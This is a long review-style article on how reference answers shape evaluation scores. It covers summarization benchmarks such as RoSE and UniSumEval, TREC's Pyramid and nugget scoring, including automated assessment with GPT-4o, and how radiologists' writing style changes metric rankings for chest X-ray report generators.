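GPT-3 came first when judges had no reference and last when they had one. BRIO and BART had an advantage on the last two instructions because they had learned from CNN/Daily Mail's highlights what its journalists tend to include. The bottom row shows most clearly that the quality of a summary and its closeness to this reference are different criteria. A system that copied the journalists' highlights word for word would get a perfect score for similarity and facts but come last when judges rated it against the article.

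The distinction also affects which metrics look trustworthy, because researchers usually validate a metric by checking that it ranks systems as people do. In RoSE, ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.84 with the similarity ratings and −0.21 with the ratings against the source. Lite³Pyramid, which automates fact checking, had the opposite pattern, with taus of −0.17 and 0.67. Researchers could truthfully report that either metric agrees or disagrees with human judgment, depending on which ratings they used.

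### Length and first impressions

Ratings against the source also reflect more than quality. They had a correlation of 0.88 with summary length, and the journalists' highlights were the shortest summaries compared. Length can't fully explain the ratings, though, because judges preferred GPT-3's summaries to BART's, which were equally long.

Judges also ranked the systems almost identically whether or not they had seen the article, even though a judge without the article can't tell whether a summary is accurate or what it leaves out. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues suspect that judges' general preferences for certain kinds of text affect their ratings even when they are supposed to be checking coverage. In a closer look at four judges who had each rated around 20 examples, a judge's ratings with the article had a correlation of 0.40 with that judge's own ratings without it, but only 0.19 with other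 judges' ratings with the article.

This fits their suspicion, but the sample is small, and the judges may simply have consistent tastes. Some people give higher marks to clear writing and others to detail, and they would do so in both tasks. Under either explanation, the average rating depends on who the judges are as well as on the instruction.

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used nine small language models as judges to choose between a human summary and a model's summary of the same text. They used only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked for model summaries of about 100, so length should have mattered little. The judges rarely chose the human summary, and all but the smallest chose the model's more often when it shared fewer words with the human one. If larger judges behave the same way, a benchmark that replaces ROUGE with a model judge could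 give higher scores to summaries that share fewer words with the reference.

### The same questions with newer models

*QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) is the closest repeat of the fact check. It compared five systems trained on CNN/Daily Mail with five general language models, including GPT-4, on 50 of RoSE's CNN/Daily Mail articles. It also replaced atomic content units with question-and-answer pairs, because the definition of a unit was vague and a summary got no credit for a partly correct one. For instance, "British firm developed the vaccine" becomes separate questions about who developed something and what they developed.

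GPT-4 ranked third of the ten systems by share of the reference's facts covered, with 0.55 against 0.56 for two versions of BRIO. It tied for fifth after a penalty for length and repetition, and came last on ROUGE-2. Fifty articles are too few to distinguish 0.55 from 0.56, but the drop to last place is large. All three results measure closeness to the same references, so choosing closeness as the criterion doesn't determine a ranking unless the study also fixes how to count facts and penalize length.

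The new way of dividing facts also raised the scores of the five systems that had been in RoSE by 10 to 15 points out of 100 compared with atomic content units, although the articles, references and summaries were the same.

People can still prefer summaries that are further from the reference. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) presents a method that builds a summary from sentences in several drafts. In a blind comparison on 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, people preferred the method's summaries 61 times and ordinary model output 26 times, even though the method's summaries overlapped less with the references.

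Human summaries can still beat those of recent models, although RoSE's judges had rated the human summaries lowest. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human references with summaries by five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Judges saw the source and all six summaries without knowing who had written them. In overall rankings on five datasets, they placed the human summary above each model's between 66 and 90 percent of the time.

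The two studies differ in several ways, including their reference summaries and their instructions to judges. The newer study's news references come from DiverseSumm, whose summaries combine several articles about one event, rather than from CNN/Daily Mail's highlights. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had judges rate informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately. On DiverseSumm, the human summaries scored 0.38 points out of 5 above the models' average on informativeness but 0.06 below it on coherence. A judge who gives only one overall mark may let a smooth style make up for missing content.

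The judges were different too. Only 167 of 787 applicants passed a test that required their ratings to resemble those of experts, which makes the results more consistent but also makes them reflect the experts' preferences. The study changed all of these things at once, so it can't show which of them put the human summaries ahead. It did rule out the explanation that the models had seen the references in training and copied from them, because newly written human summaries had an even larger lead on informativeness and faithfulness.

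### Who decides what matters

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues see their results as a reason to keep references. A summary has to leave things out, so judging one requires deciding which content matters and how long the summary should be. If the instructions don't specify this, judges fall back on their general preferences. Developers also train language models on human preferences, so a model could do well with such judges without being better at the task. A reference gives every judge the same target, and dividing it into single facts leaves them less room to disagree. Agreement was 0.75 when judges checked for single facts but only 0.27 when they rated overall similarity to a reference.

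This is a good argument for specifying the content in advance, but a weaker one for using one person's summary as the specification. The agreement of 0.75 is about whether a fact is present, which is fairly easy to see. Judges don't have to decide whether the fact matters, which is harder, because the journalist has already decided that. If a second journalist had mentioned the pundits' view of Ospina's collision, GPT-3 would have scored higher with the same summary. CNN/Daily Mail's highlights are an especially doubtful standard, since some contain facts that aren't in the article or refer to other stories.

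*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) had a model write new references, citing the poor quality of the originals and the roughly 15 minutes a freelance writer takes to write each summary. The new references may well be better summaries, but *References Matter* found that language models' summaries vary less than people's. A system could therefore score higher just because it writes like the model that wrote the references.

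Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *UniSumEval*, took the important facts from the source text instead of from anyone's summary. Their benchmark has 225 texts from nine fields, including news, medical papers and meetings. GPT-4 Turbo proposed a list of key facts for each text, other models removed those that most of them rejected, and crowd workers checked that the rest were correct and important. People then used the list to grade summaries by nine systems on three measures:

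- Faithfulness is the share of the summary's sentences that have no factual errors.
- Completeness is the share of key facts that the summary contains.
- Conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact.

When completeness and conciseness are scored separately, a long summary can gain on the first and lose on the second, so evaluators don't need to choose an α. A system also gets credit for any important fact on the list, even if a journalist would have left it out.

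But the list is still a reference set, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the first draft of it. The crowd workers could reject a proposed fact but not add a missing one, and they kept 2,509 of 2,673, or 94 percent. GPT-4 Turbo also had the highest completeness of the nine systems. It may have been the best summarizer, but any system would more easily include facts it had itself picked out as important.

Later benchmarks have developed this approach. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) adapts the choice of key facts to each field and adds a second language. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, used the approach to compare 28 models on 1,800 conversations. They excluded the models that ran the evaluation from the comparison, which avoids the problem with GPT-4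 Turbo. However, people had even less say in what counted as important. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the facts and reviewed its own list, and human experts decided only on those it rejected. About 94 percent of the final 27,631 key facts were included without a human decision.

Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that their completeness score gives every key fact the same weight. A summary of the council story loses as much for omitting the date as for omitting the vote. Earlier evaluation campaigns weighted each fact by how many of several experts included it in their summaries.

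## Shared evaluation campaigns: pooling several experts' answers into weighted facts

In an evaluation campaign, every team runs its system on the same questions and submits the output by a deadline, and one organiser scores all of it with the same references, judges and code. WMT does this for translation. The best-known campaign for search and question answering is TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run for more than thirty years.

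While preparing for TREC 2026, a team at RMIT University compared its system with the organisers' baseline on 20 questions (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026, *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*). The system won 17.5 percent of the comparisons with one OpenAI model as judge and 45 percent with another. Such figures can be compared across teams only if the teams use the same judge.

Campaigns also have the resources to ask several experts about the same text, so a score doesn't have to depend on one person's judgment of what matters.

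### The Pyramid method

In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method for scoring summaries. As Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown explain in *The Pyramid Method* (2007), summaries with different content can be equally good, so the method starts with several people summarizing the same text. Annotators then identify the facts in these summaries, which are similar to RoSE's atomic content units, and weight each fact by the number of summaries that include it.

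Suppose four editors summarize the council story.

| Fact | Editors who included it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The council approved the budget | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Property tax will rise | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| The budget is next year's | 1, 3 | 2 |
| A library will close | 2, 4 | 2 |
| The vote was five to four | 3 | 1 |
| Protesters gathered outside | 4 | 1 |

A system's score is the total weight of the facts in its summary divided by the largest total possible with the same number of facts. If system A reports the approval, the library and the protesters, its total is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The best three facts total 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so A scores 0.78. System B reports only the approval and the tax rise, which total 4 + 3 = 7. This is the largest total possible with two facts, so B scores 1.

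A later version of the score divides by the best total possible with the average number of facts in the editors' summaries. That average is about three here, so A and B both score 0.78. The original formula rewards choosing important facts, and the later one also requires a summary to include enough of them.

The weights depend on who the editors are and how many take part. With only three of the four editors, A's score would be 0.86 without editor 1 or without editor 3, 0.71 without editor 2, and 0.50 without editor 4, whose answer, like A's, covered the library and the protesters.

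### Nuggets at TREC

TREC's method needs only one expert per question. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot with eight systems and 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?". An assessor read all the systems' answers and a definition written in advance, then listed the relevant facts, called nuggets. A fact qualified as a nugget if the assessor could decide, yes or no, whether an answer contained it. The assessor marked some nuggets as vital, meaning a good answer must include them. The rest, later called "okay", were acceptable but not required. The assessor then checked each answer for each nugget, regardless of wording.

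The score combines two quantities:

recall = vital nuggets in the answer / all vital nuggets on the list

precision = 1 if the answer fits its length allowance, otherwise allowance / length

The allowance is 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget in the answer, whether vital or okay. Length stands in for true precision because assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in an answer. The final score combines recall and this length-based precision using the ROUGE-L formula, with β = 5 in the pilot, so recall counts far more.

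For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the assessor listed six nuggets, three of them vital: his profession (actor), his accident, and his treatment. One system's answer included the first two and an okay nugget about his campaigning. The answer's recall was 2/3, and it was well within its 300-character allowance, so it scored 0.68. A 600-character answer with the same nuggets would still have scored 0.66.

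Two assessors independently made a list of facts for each question in the pilot. All eight systems scored higher with the second assessor, by between 0.04 and 0.11, but only two systems with nearly equal scores swapped places. The rankings were therefore mostly comparable between assessors, though the scores were not. The ranking was more sensitive to the scoring formula. When Voorhees gave precision more weight, a system with very short answers rose from fourth to first.

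TREC also measured how consistently one assessor applied a list. In 2004, some teams submitted pairs of runs (a run is one system's complete set of answers) with identical answers to the open-ended questions. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that NIST left differences between their scores uncorrected to show the natural error rate. One of the 13 pairs had different scores on 12 of the 64 questions, but no pair's averages differed by more than 0.012. The choice of questions added more uncertainty. An analysis of the previous year's 50 questions had found that two runs' scores needed to differ by 0.1 for 95 percent confidence that one run was better, and few did.

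### Who decides which facts are vital

Because okay nuggets add nothing to recall, an answer without a vital nugget scores zero. *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) reports that the median score was zero on 41 of the 64 questions in 2004. For a 2005 question about the F16 fighter jet, the only vital nugget was that the first ones were built in 1974, so an answer that described the aircraft well but left out that fact would score zero.

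Their remedy applied the Pyramid idea to nuggets. Nine more people labelled every nugget from three years of TREC as vital or okay, which made ten opinions with the original assessor's. A nugget's weight is the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest such number for that question. These are the weights for AARP, an American organization for older people:

| Nugget | NIST assessor's label | Weight |
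|---|---|---|
| Largest seniors organization | vital | 1.0 |
| Membership eligibility is 50+ | vital | 0.9 |
| 30+ million members | vital | 0.8 |
| Largest dues-paying organization | vital | 0.7 |
| Most of its work done by volunteers | okay | 0.2 |
| Spends heavily on research and education | okay | 0.1 |
| Receives millions for product endorsements | okay | 0.1 |
| Receives millions from product endorsements | okay | 0.1 |
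| Abbreviated name to attract boomers | okay | 0.0 |

Recall becomes the weight of the facts an answer includes divided by the total weight, which here is 3.9. An answer that mentions only the volunteers now has a recall of 0.05 instead of zero.

Replacing the official labels with one other person's changed the order of about one pair of runs in twenty (average tau was between 0.88 and 0.92, depending on the year). The ranking from the pooled weights agreed better with each individual's ranking (average tau was between 0.93 and 0.94), partly because each person's labels helped set the weights. Most of the gain came from adding a second person, but the number of questions with a median of zero kept falling until about five people had contributed.

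TREC adopted the method in 2006, and Dang and Lin, in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (2007), found that it made the evaluation more stable. But it pools less than the original Pyramid method, because the extra assessors vote on the importance of facts that one person has already listed, whereas the four editors each choose their own facts. Lin and Demner-Fushman acknowledge that their shortcut can miss important nuggets, but think the amount of work it saves justifies the risk.

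### Automating the assessor

In 2024, TREC revived nugget-based evaluation for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers used GPT-4o for both parts of the assessor's job. The model built a list of up to 30 nuggets from the relevant passages and labelled each as vital or okay. The organisers kept the top 20. GPT-4o then labelled each nugget as fully supported, partly supported or not supported by each answer. The main score is the share of vital nuggets with full support. It has no length penalty, but answers were limited to 400 words.

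Writing nuggets by hand took an assessor about 2.5 hours per question, and editing a list drafted by GPT-4o took about one hour. NIST's assessors could judge 45 runs on 56 of the 301 questions, while GPT-4o covered every run and every question.

The next table compares rankings by the main score with rankings from human matching, using Kendall's tau. In its last row, GPT-4o matched nuggets that people had edited.

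| Automatic method | Human method | Whole runs | Runs on one question (average) | All individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes and matches | People edit GPT-4o's nuggets and match them | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o only matches | Same | Strong | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Fully automatic scoring agreed less well with fully manual scoring, where people wrote the nuggets from scratch. Tau for whole runs was 0.73, so about one pair of runs in seven changed order. Part of the drop comes from the small sample. Only 20 questions had manual nuggets, and tau was also lower, at 0.83, on 20 of the questions with edited nuggets. The rest may be because assessors who start from GPT-4o's draft stay close to it, in which case the 0.89 for edited nuggets partly measures GPT-4o's agreement with itself.

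Averaging over many questions cancels out much of the disagreement about individual answers. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic method can replace human assessors for ranking systems but is inadequate for diagnosing single answers. They did not measure how much two human assessors would disagree on the same answers, so it's unclear how much of the remaining disagreement is due to GPT-4o.

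Human and automatic matching can also rank runs in much the same order but give them different scores. In 2024, with the same human-edited nuggets, people found full support in 35.6 percent of their checks and GPT-4o in 27.2 percent. The gap went the other way in 2025. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 20 runs on 22 questions, and every run scored between 0.03 and 0.16 higher when GPT-4.1 matched the nuggets than when people matched the same ones. The 2024 percentages include okay nuggets and the 2025 scores don't, but the reversal makes it risky to correct automatic scores by a fixed amount.

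The organisers scored the 2025 runs in four ways. These are the four runs that came first when people did the matching:

| Run | People edit nuggets and match | People edit, model matches | Models write and match, people choose relevant documents | Models do everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| uema2lab_B4 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
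| combined | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

The top two runs change places twice from left to right. With so few questions, a gap of 0.02 could easily be chance, so neither order is reliable. The change in the overall level of the scores is harder to attribute to chance. A run scoring 0.43 would have won under the first method but been well behind the leaders under the third.

The 2026 campaign scored nuggets and citations and added direct human comparisons of answers. Zendel and colleagues entered two of their runs in these comparisons. In the first batch of 17 questions, assessors judged answers as a whole and preferred the run built on GLM-5, an open-weight model, although it covered fewer nuggets. In the second batch of 25, assessors used nuggets as a guide and preferred the run built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two batches also had different questions, so the change in instructions may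 not fully explain the reversal. Still, the result resembles RoSE's, where GPT-3 came first or last depending on whether judges had a reference.

### Comparing one campaign with another

Scores within a campaign are comparable because all systems are scored against the same list, however arbitrary it is. A different assessor could divide the same information differently. The AARP list includes the endorsements twice in almost the same words, so one sentence earns credit for two nuggets. Lin and Demner-Fushman explain that assessors wrote these lists as notes for themselves and never meant other people to use them.

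Pradeep and colleagues print five nuggets from an automatic list and five from a human-edited list for a question about African rulers' part in the slave trade. One answer fully supports two of the four vital nuggets in the automatic sample and the only vital nugget in the human-edited one, so it scores 0.50 on the first and 1 on the second. If okay nuggets also count, the answer scores higher on the automatic sample, with 0.40 compared with 0.20 on the human-edited one, which lists the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors as three separate facts.

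The number of nuggets can vary even more. RAGTIME, a TREC campaign for reports based on news in four languages, tried two procedures in 2025 (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*). In the trial round, language models turned passages that assessors had highlighted into an average of 146 nugget questions per report. In the main round, assessors decided what a good report should answer and wrote the questions themselves, averaging 16 per report. The reports were limited to 2,000 characters, far too short to cover 146 questions.

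Where possible, NIST has the person who made a nugget list also match answers against it, which reduces inconsistency. This helps comparisons within a campaign but not between campaigns, because each new one has new questions and often new rules. RMIT's Kun-Third run covered 39 percent of vital nuggets under human matching in 2025, and the university's best run covered 89 percent in the first batch of 2026. The newer system may well be better, but the 2026 campaign also used a different document collection and, according to *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), allowed answers of up to 1,024 words instead of 400, leaving room for many more nuggets.

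Reusing an old campaign's nuggets keeps the questions the same, but the scoring rule can still differ. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) measures nugget coverage with two programs. One counts a nugget only if the answer cites a document that contains it, and the other does not require a citation.

### Correct facts that no expert listed

A system built after a campaign may give a correct and useful fact that isn't on the list. Suppose system B adds that the mayor abstained, a true fact that none of the four editors mentioned. Under the original Pyramid formula, B's score falls from 1 to 0.78, because the extra fact has no weight but raises the best possible total from 7 to 9. In TREC's older scoring, an unlisted fact uses up characters without adding to the allowance. The newer nugget scores don't count it, so its only disadvantage is the space it takes up.

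Scoring that ignores unlisted statements also leaves false ones unpenalized. TREC scores citations separately, which can reveal false claims that the cited document doesn't support. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes a third kind of nugget, "avoid", for wrong or unwanted information. This would penalize errors that an expert has anticipated, but not new ones.

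Organisers guard against missing facts mainly by pooling, which means building the reference set from the output of many different systems. The early TREC assessors read every participant's answers before finishing their lists. RAGTIME's assessors drew nuggets from documents that participants had cited or retrieved, and the organisers ran a separate search task partly to widen this pool for later users. They also wrote the nuggets for reuse, and tested their reusability by having Llama 3 apply them to reports of up to 10,000 characters that no assessor had matched by hand.

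Search researchers have good evidence that pooling works for documents. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) reports a test in which the organisers removed each run's contribution from the pool and rescored the run as if it had arrived later. The ranking hardly changed, with a tau of about 0.99, and a harsher version still gave at least 0.95. Those runs all came from the same year, so they may have resembled one another, but *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) finds that a collection from 1999 could still be used to score modern systems fairly.

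Nuggets are easier to miss than documents, because an assessor who reads a relevant document still has to decide which of its facts to list. Even if the pool contains every relevant document, the list can therefore omit a fact that a later system reports.

*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024), which set out the approach RAGTIME uses, instead treats nuggets as "opinions instead of facts", because someone has to choose what the reader needs. On this view, leaving out the mayor's abstention is a decision about content rather than a gap in the list. That is reasonable when the request describes the reader, as RAGTIME's requests do, and the assessor considered the fact and rejected it, but it doesn't help if the assessor never came across the fact.

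Organisers could measure how often this happens. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) counts the unjudged documents a new system returns and how many of them are relevant. The same could be done for facts, but an expert would have to check every unlisted claim in each new system's answers, which is much of the work that reference answers are supposed to save.

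## Chest X-ray reports: how the radiologist's way of writing changes the ranking

A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray writes a report for the doctor who ordered it. The findings section describes what the image shows, and the impression section summarizes what matters most. Researchers reuse these reports as reference answers for AI systems that write reports from images. The radiologists had no annotation guideline, so the reports reflect their own habits and those of their hospitals.

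### Preparing the reference

The standard source is MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 227,835 reports from one Boston hospital, with their X-rays. Researchers have made different choices about which sections of the reports to use and how to clean up the text. Nicolson, Dowling and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-ray Report Generation*, criticized a set of references that the developers of R2Gen, a 2020 report generator, had prepared and many later papers reused. These references leave out the impression, put the findings in lower case and stop after 100 tokens, which cuts text from 10 percent of the findings sections in the test set. In one report, the cut removed everything the radiologist had written about the spine, including a wedged vertebra that might have worsened, so a system that reported the vertebra would get no credit for it.

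The test sets differ too. Nicolson and colleagues used 1,624 examinations whose reports had both sections. *Interactive and Explainable Region-guided Radiology Report Generation* (Tanida, Müller and colleagues, 2023) used only the findings and tested on 32,711 images from a different split of the data. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted 2,347 examinations with a findings section in the official test set, while *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,882 in the same set, perhaps because it used a language model to extract the sections from the free text.

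Letter case affects scores here, as it does in translation. When Tanida and colleagues lowercased the references, their system's BLEU-1, which counts single words, rose from 0.373 to 0.400, and its BLEU-4, the standard version, rose from 0.126 to 0.135. Two rival systems, whose developers had apparently lowercased their references, had published BLEU-1 scores of 0.392 and 0.395. Lowercasing therefore moved Tanida's system from behind both rivals to ahead of them, though neither order is reliable because the test sets also differed.

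### Why a 2026 review doesn't rank the results

Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, declined to rank published results. They argue that a fair comparison requires the same dataset, patient split, text processing and scoring code, and that published studies differ in these. For example, R2Gen has a published BLEU-4 of 0.103, while BioViL-T, a newer system from 2023, has 0.092. The two papers used different test splits, so the lower score doesn't show that BioViL-T is worse.

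Scores for the same system vary even more. Nicolson and colleagues ran the released versions of several older systems on their own test set, whose references were minimally processed.

| System | Published BLEU-4 | BLEU-4 when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | 0.103 | 0.056 |
| CMN | 0.106 | 0.058 |
| CvT2DistilGPT2 | 0.124 | 0.064 |

All three scores fell by almost half, but the order stayed the same. Anyone who compared a new system's score on this test set with the published scores would badly underrate the new system. The rerun changed the test set and the text processing together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

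Tanida and colleagues recommend metrics that compare diagnoses instead of words, because letter case and phrasing should not affect them. The most common one uses CheXbert, a program that labels a report for 14 categories: 12 kinds of abnormality, medical devices, and "no finding". An F1 score measures how well the generated report's labels match the reference's. But this score also has settings, and R2Gen has at least four published values for it.

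| R2Gen's F1 | How the researchers calculated it |
|---|---|
| 0.346 | Five conditions, pooled over all reports, with "uncertain" counted as present |
| 0.276 | The original paper's figure, from CheXpert, an older labelling program |
| 0.228 | All 14 categories, averaged over reports, with "uncertain" counted as absent |
| 0.160 | All 14 categories, averaged over categories, on Nicolson and colleagues' test set |

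### How radiology metrics compare two reports

Several newer metrics try to compare the medical content of two reports in more detail.

| Metric | How it works |
|---|---|
| RadGraph-F1 | A trained model extracts body parts, observations and the links between them from both reports, and an F1 score measures the overlap |
| RaTEScore | A program extracts medical terms, gives credit for synonyms and gives more weight to terms that matter for diagnosis |
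| RadCliQ-v1 | A formula combines several other metrics, including RadGraph-F1 and BERTScore, to predict how many errors radiologists would count, so lower is better |
| GREEN | A language model lists the findings that match the reference and the errors |
| CRIMSON | A language model compares the reports but ignores normal findings |

These metrics can still depend on wording. Nicolson and colleagues tested a version of the RadGraph score on the sentence "Right lower lobe opacity is worrisome for consolidation, possibly due to pneumonia". A correct paraphrase, with "concerning for" instead of "worrisome for" and similar changes, scored 0.5. Two copies of the original with one error each, the wrong part of the lung in one and tuberculosis instead of pneumonia in the other, both scored 0.83. These examples show that an accurate paraphrase can score lower than a copied sentence with a serious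 error, but they don't show how often this happens, because the team chose them to promote a competing metric.

Systems also lose points for correct statements that the radiologist left out. Tanida and colleagues print a report by their system that covers everything in the reference and adds four correct statements that the patient doesn't have certain problems. They consider these additions harmless, although they lower ROUGE-L. In their view, a radiologist's decision to mention a normal body part is arbitrary, so a model can't learn to predict it.

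### Rewriting a report without changing its meaning

Jeong and colleagues measured how much radiologists' writing habits affect scores. With a radiologist's help, they listed eight ways reports on the same image can differ even when the radiologists agree about what it shows.

| Practice | One way | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | A heading for each body part | Continuous sentences |
| Section | Comparison with an earlier X-ray in the findings | The same comparison in the impression |
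| Scope | Every finding, normal or abnormal | Mainly the important abnormal findings |
| Anatomical detail | "right upper lobe anterior segment" | "right lung" |
| Measurements | "cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55" | "mild cardiomegaly" (a slightly enlarged heart) |
| Terminology | "cardiomegaly" | "enlarged cardiac silhouette" |
| Uncertainty | "worrisome for" | "concerning for" |
| Negation | "No pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." | "Pleural spaces are clear." |

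They then built REREF, which rewrites a reference to change one practice at a time. OpenAI's o3 model writes a new version, and a second call to o3 checks that the medical meaning is the same and that the intended change is there. If the new version fails, the model tries again, up to five times. Some changes are impossible for a given report. For example, o3 can't add a measurement without inventing it. The method produces up to 12 versions of each report, because some practices can change in either direction.

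Thirteen radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports. In 98.8 percent of pairs, they judged the two reports either equivalent (89.4 percent) or different only in minor ways that would not affect a patient's treatment (9.4 percent). In the other six pairs, the difference might affect treatment. The radiologists also rated the rewritten report at least as realistic as the original in 92.7 percent of pairs.

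Part of this result was likely because the radiologists were told to count two reports as equivalent if one lists every normal finding and the other mentions only the key abnormalities. The check therefore shows that the rewritten reports meet the researchers' definition of equivalence, which a doctor who wants every normal finding listed might not accept. Changes in the level of detail also led to more minor differences than other changes did. Still, six serious changes in 480 pairs are far too few to explain the larger shifts in average scores.

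### From 0.833 to 0

The main experiment used nine open models and 13,533 examinations from four collections, including MIMIC-CXR. The models' outputs stayed the same, and only the references changed.

In one example from IU X-ray, a smaller collection from Indiana, the reference mentions a stable granuloma (a small, usually harmless nodule) in the left lung and describes the pleura, the lining around the lungs, as normal. The model CheXagent missed the granuloma in its report but correctly found nothing wrong with the pleura. GREEN credited the report for the pleura and scored it 0.833.

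The rewritten reference still mentions the granuloma but summarizes the normal findings more generally. GREEN's language model no longer counted CheXagent's statement about the pleura as a match, and the score fell to 0. GREEN divides the number of matched findings by that number plus the number of clinically significant errors. Five matches and one error would give 0.833, but a report with no matches scores 0 however few errors it has. Short references contain few findings to match, so they carry an especially high risk of a 0 score.

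The fall to 0 is an extreme case, so Jeong and colleagues also measured how average scores changed for all 36 combinations of model and collection. To compare metrics with different scales, they divided each change by the standard deviation of that metric's original averages. The table shows the spread of these changes, which is the width of the range containing the middle half of them.

| Metric | Average spread over the 12 rewritings | Largest spread |
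|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.083 | 0.345 |
| GREEN | 0.245 | 0.739 |
| RaTEScore | 0.384 | 1.443 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.512 | 1.101 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.741 | 1.542 |

A wide spread suggests that the order of the models could change, although some of the spread comes from differences between the collections. CRIMSON was the most stable of the five, but it still shifted noticeably when the rewriting shortened the list of findings or moved content between sections. Moving content had an effect partly because the researchers scored only the findings section, so anything moved to the impression disappeared from the reference.

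### How Libra lost its lead

Some rewritings of the reference reports match one model's wording better than another's. One merges separate statements about the heart and the mediastinum (the central part of the chest) into a single statement about the "cardiomediastinal" outline. The model MedVersa uses that word in 59.6 percent of its reports on ReXGradient-160K, one of the four collections, and MedGemma-4B uses it in 0.7 percent. After the rewriting, MedVersa's RadCliQ-v1 score improved by 0.07 and MedGemma-4B's worsened by 0.13, although the reports generated by both models were unchanged.

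The clearest reversal involves the models Libra and CheXOne on MIMIC-CXR. With the original references, Libra had the best RadCliQ-v1 score of the nine models and CheXOne was third, significantly behind Libra. The researchers repeated the comparison with each of the 12 rewritings:

- Libra was still significantly ahead in 2, including the one that turns reports into continuous sentences.
- The two models were statistically tied in 4, including the one that reduces anatomical detail.
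- CheXOne was significantly ahead in 6, including the one that shortens the list of findings, which put CheXOne first overall and Libra second.

The true effect of a change in reporting practice could be larger than measured, because when o3 couldn't rewrite a report in the intended way, the researchers kept the score from the original reference. Each comparison therefore mixes old and new references.

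Most pairs of models were more stable than this one. Comparing nine models in pairs on each of four collections gives 144 comparisons. With RadCliQ-v1, the median rewriting reversed the order of the two models and changed the statistical conclusion in 7.0 percent of comparisons, or about 10. The share was 7.6 percent with RadGraph-F1 and 4.7 percent with RaTEScore, and such changes were rare with CRIMSON and CheXbert.

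But real radiologists differ in several habits at once, so the researchers also imitated one who writes briefly and uses little anatomical detail. With references written in that style, even CRIMSON reversed the order in 6.2 percent of comparisons, though some of those gaps may have been too small to matter.

The experiment isolates writing style, because every version of a reference comes from one radiologist's reading of the image. A second radiologist reporting on the same X-ray might also disagree with the first about what it shows, so replacing the radiologist would probably change scores more than REREF does.

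### Reports from six countries

An earlier study, *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024), used reports with real differences in style. It collected 40 reports from one hospital in each of six countries: Australia, Germany, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United States. The Taiwanese reports contain many abbreviations, such as "Rt" for "right"; the American ones are long and often have subheadings; and the German ones are machine translations with odd words such as "delineable".

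GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, then added a few errors to the rewrite to imitate the output of an imperfect AI system. The researchers scored this faulty report twice, once against the original and once against the error-free rewrite. Both references describe the same patient, so a metric that ignores style should give the same score each time.

In all six countries, six of the seven metrics gave significantly better scores when the styles matched. These metrics were BLEU-2, BERTScore, a CheXbert similarity score, RadGraph-F1 and two versions of RadCliQ. The exception was FineRadScore, which used GPT-4 to compare the reports line by line and count the lines that needed correcting.

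The test probably overstates the effect of style. GPT-4 made the faulty report by changing a few lines of the rewritten one, and was instructed to leave the rest unchanged. The two therefore shared whole sentences as well as a style, and a real system's output wouldn't match its reference so closely. GPT-4 may also have changed the meaning of some reports when it rewrote them. It was instructed to guess at unclear abbreviations, and an expert checked only 10 of the 240 results.

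The researchers also tested whether the metrics agreed with human readers. A radiology resident and an internal medicine specialist counted the errors in the faulty reports, and the researchers calculated how well each metric's ranking of a hospital's reports matched these counts.

| Metric | Correlation with original references | Correlation with rewritten references |
|---|---|---|
| FineRadScore with GPT-4 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.78 |
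| RadCliQ-v1 | −0.25 to 0.19 | −0.16 to 0.30 |
| RadGraph-F1 | −0.27 to 0.21 | −0.14 to 0.30 |
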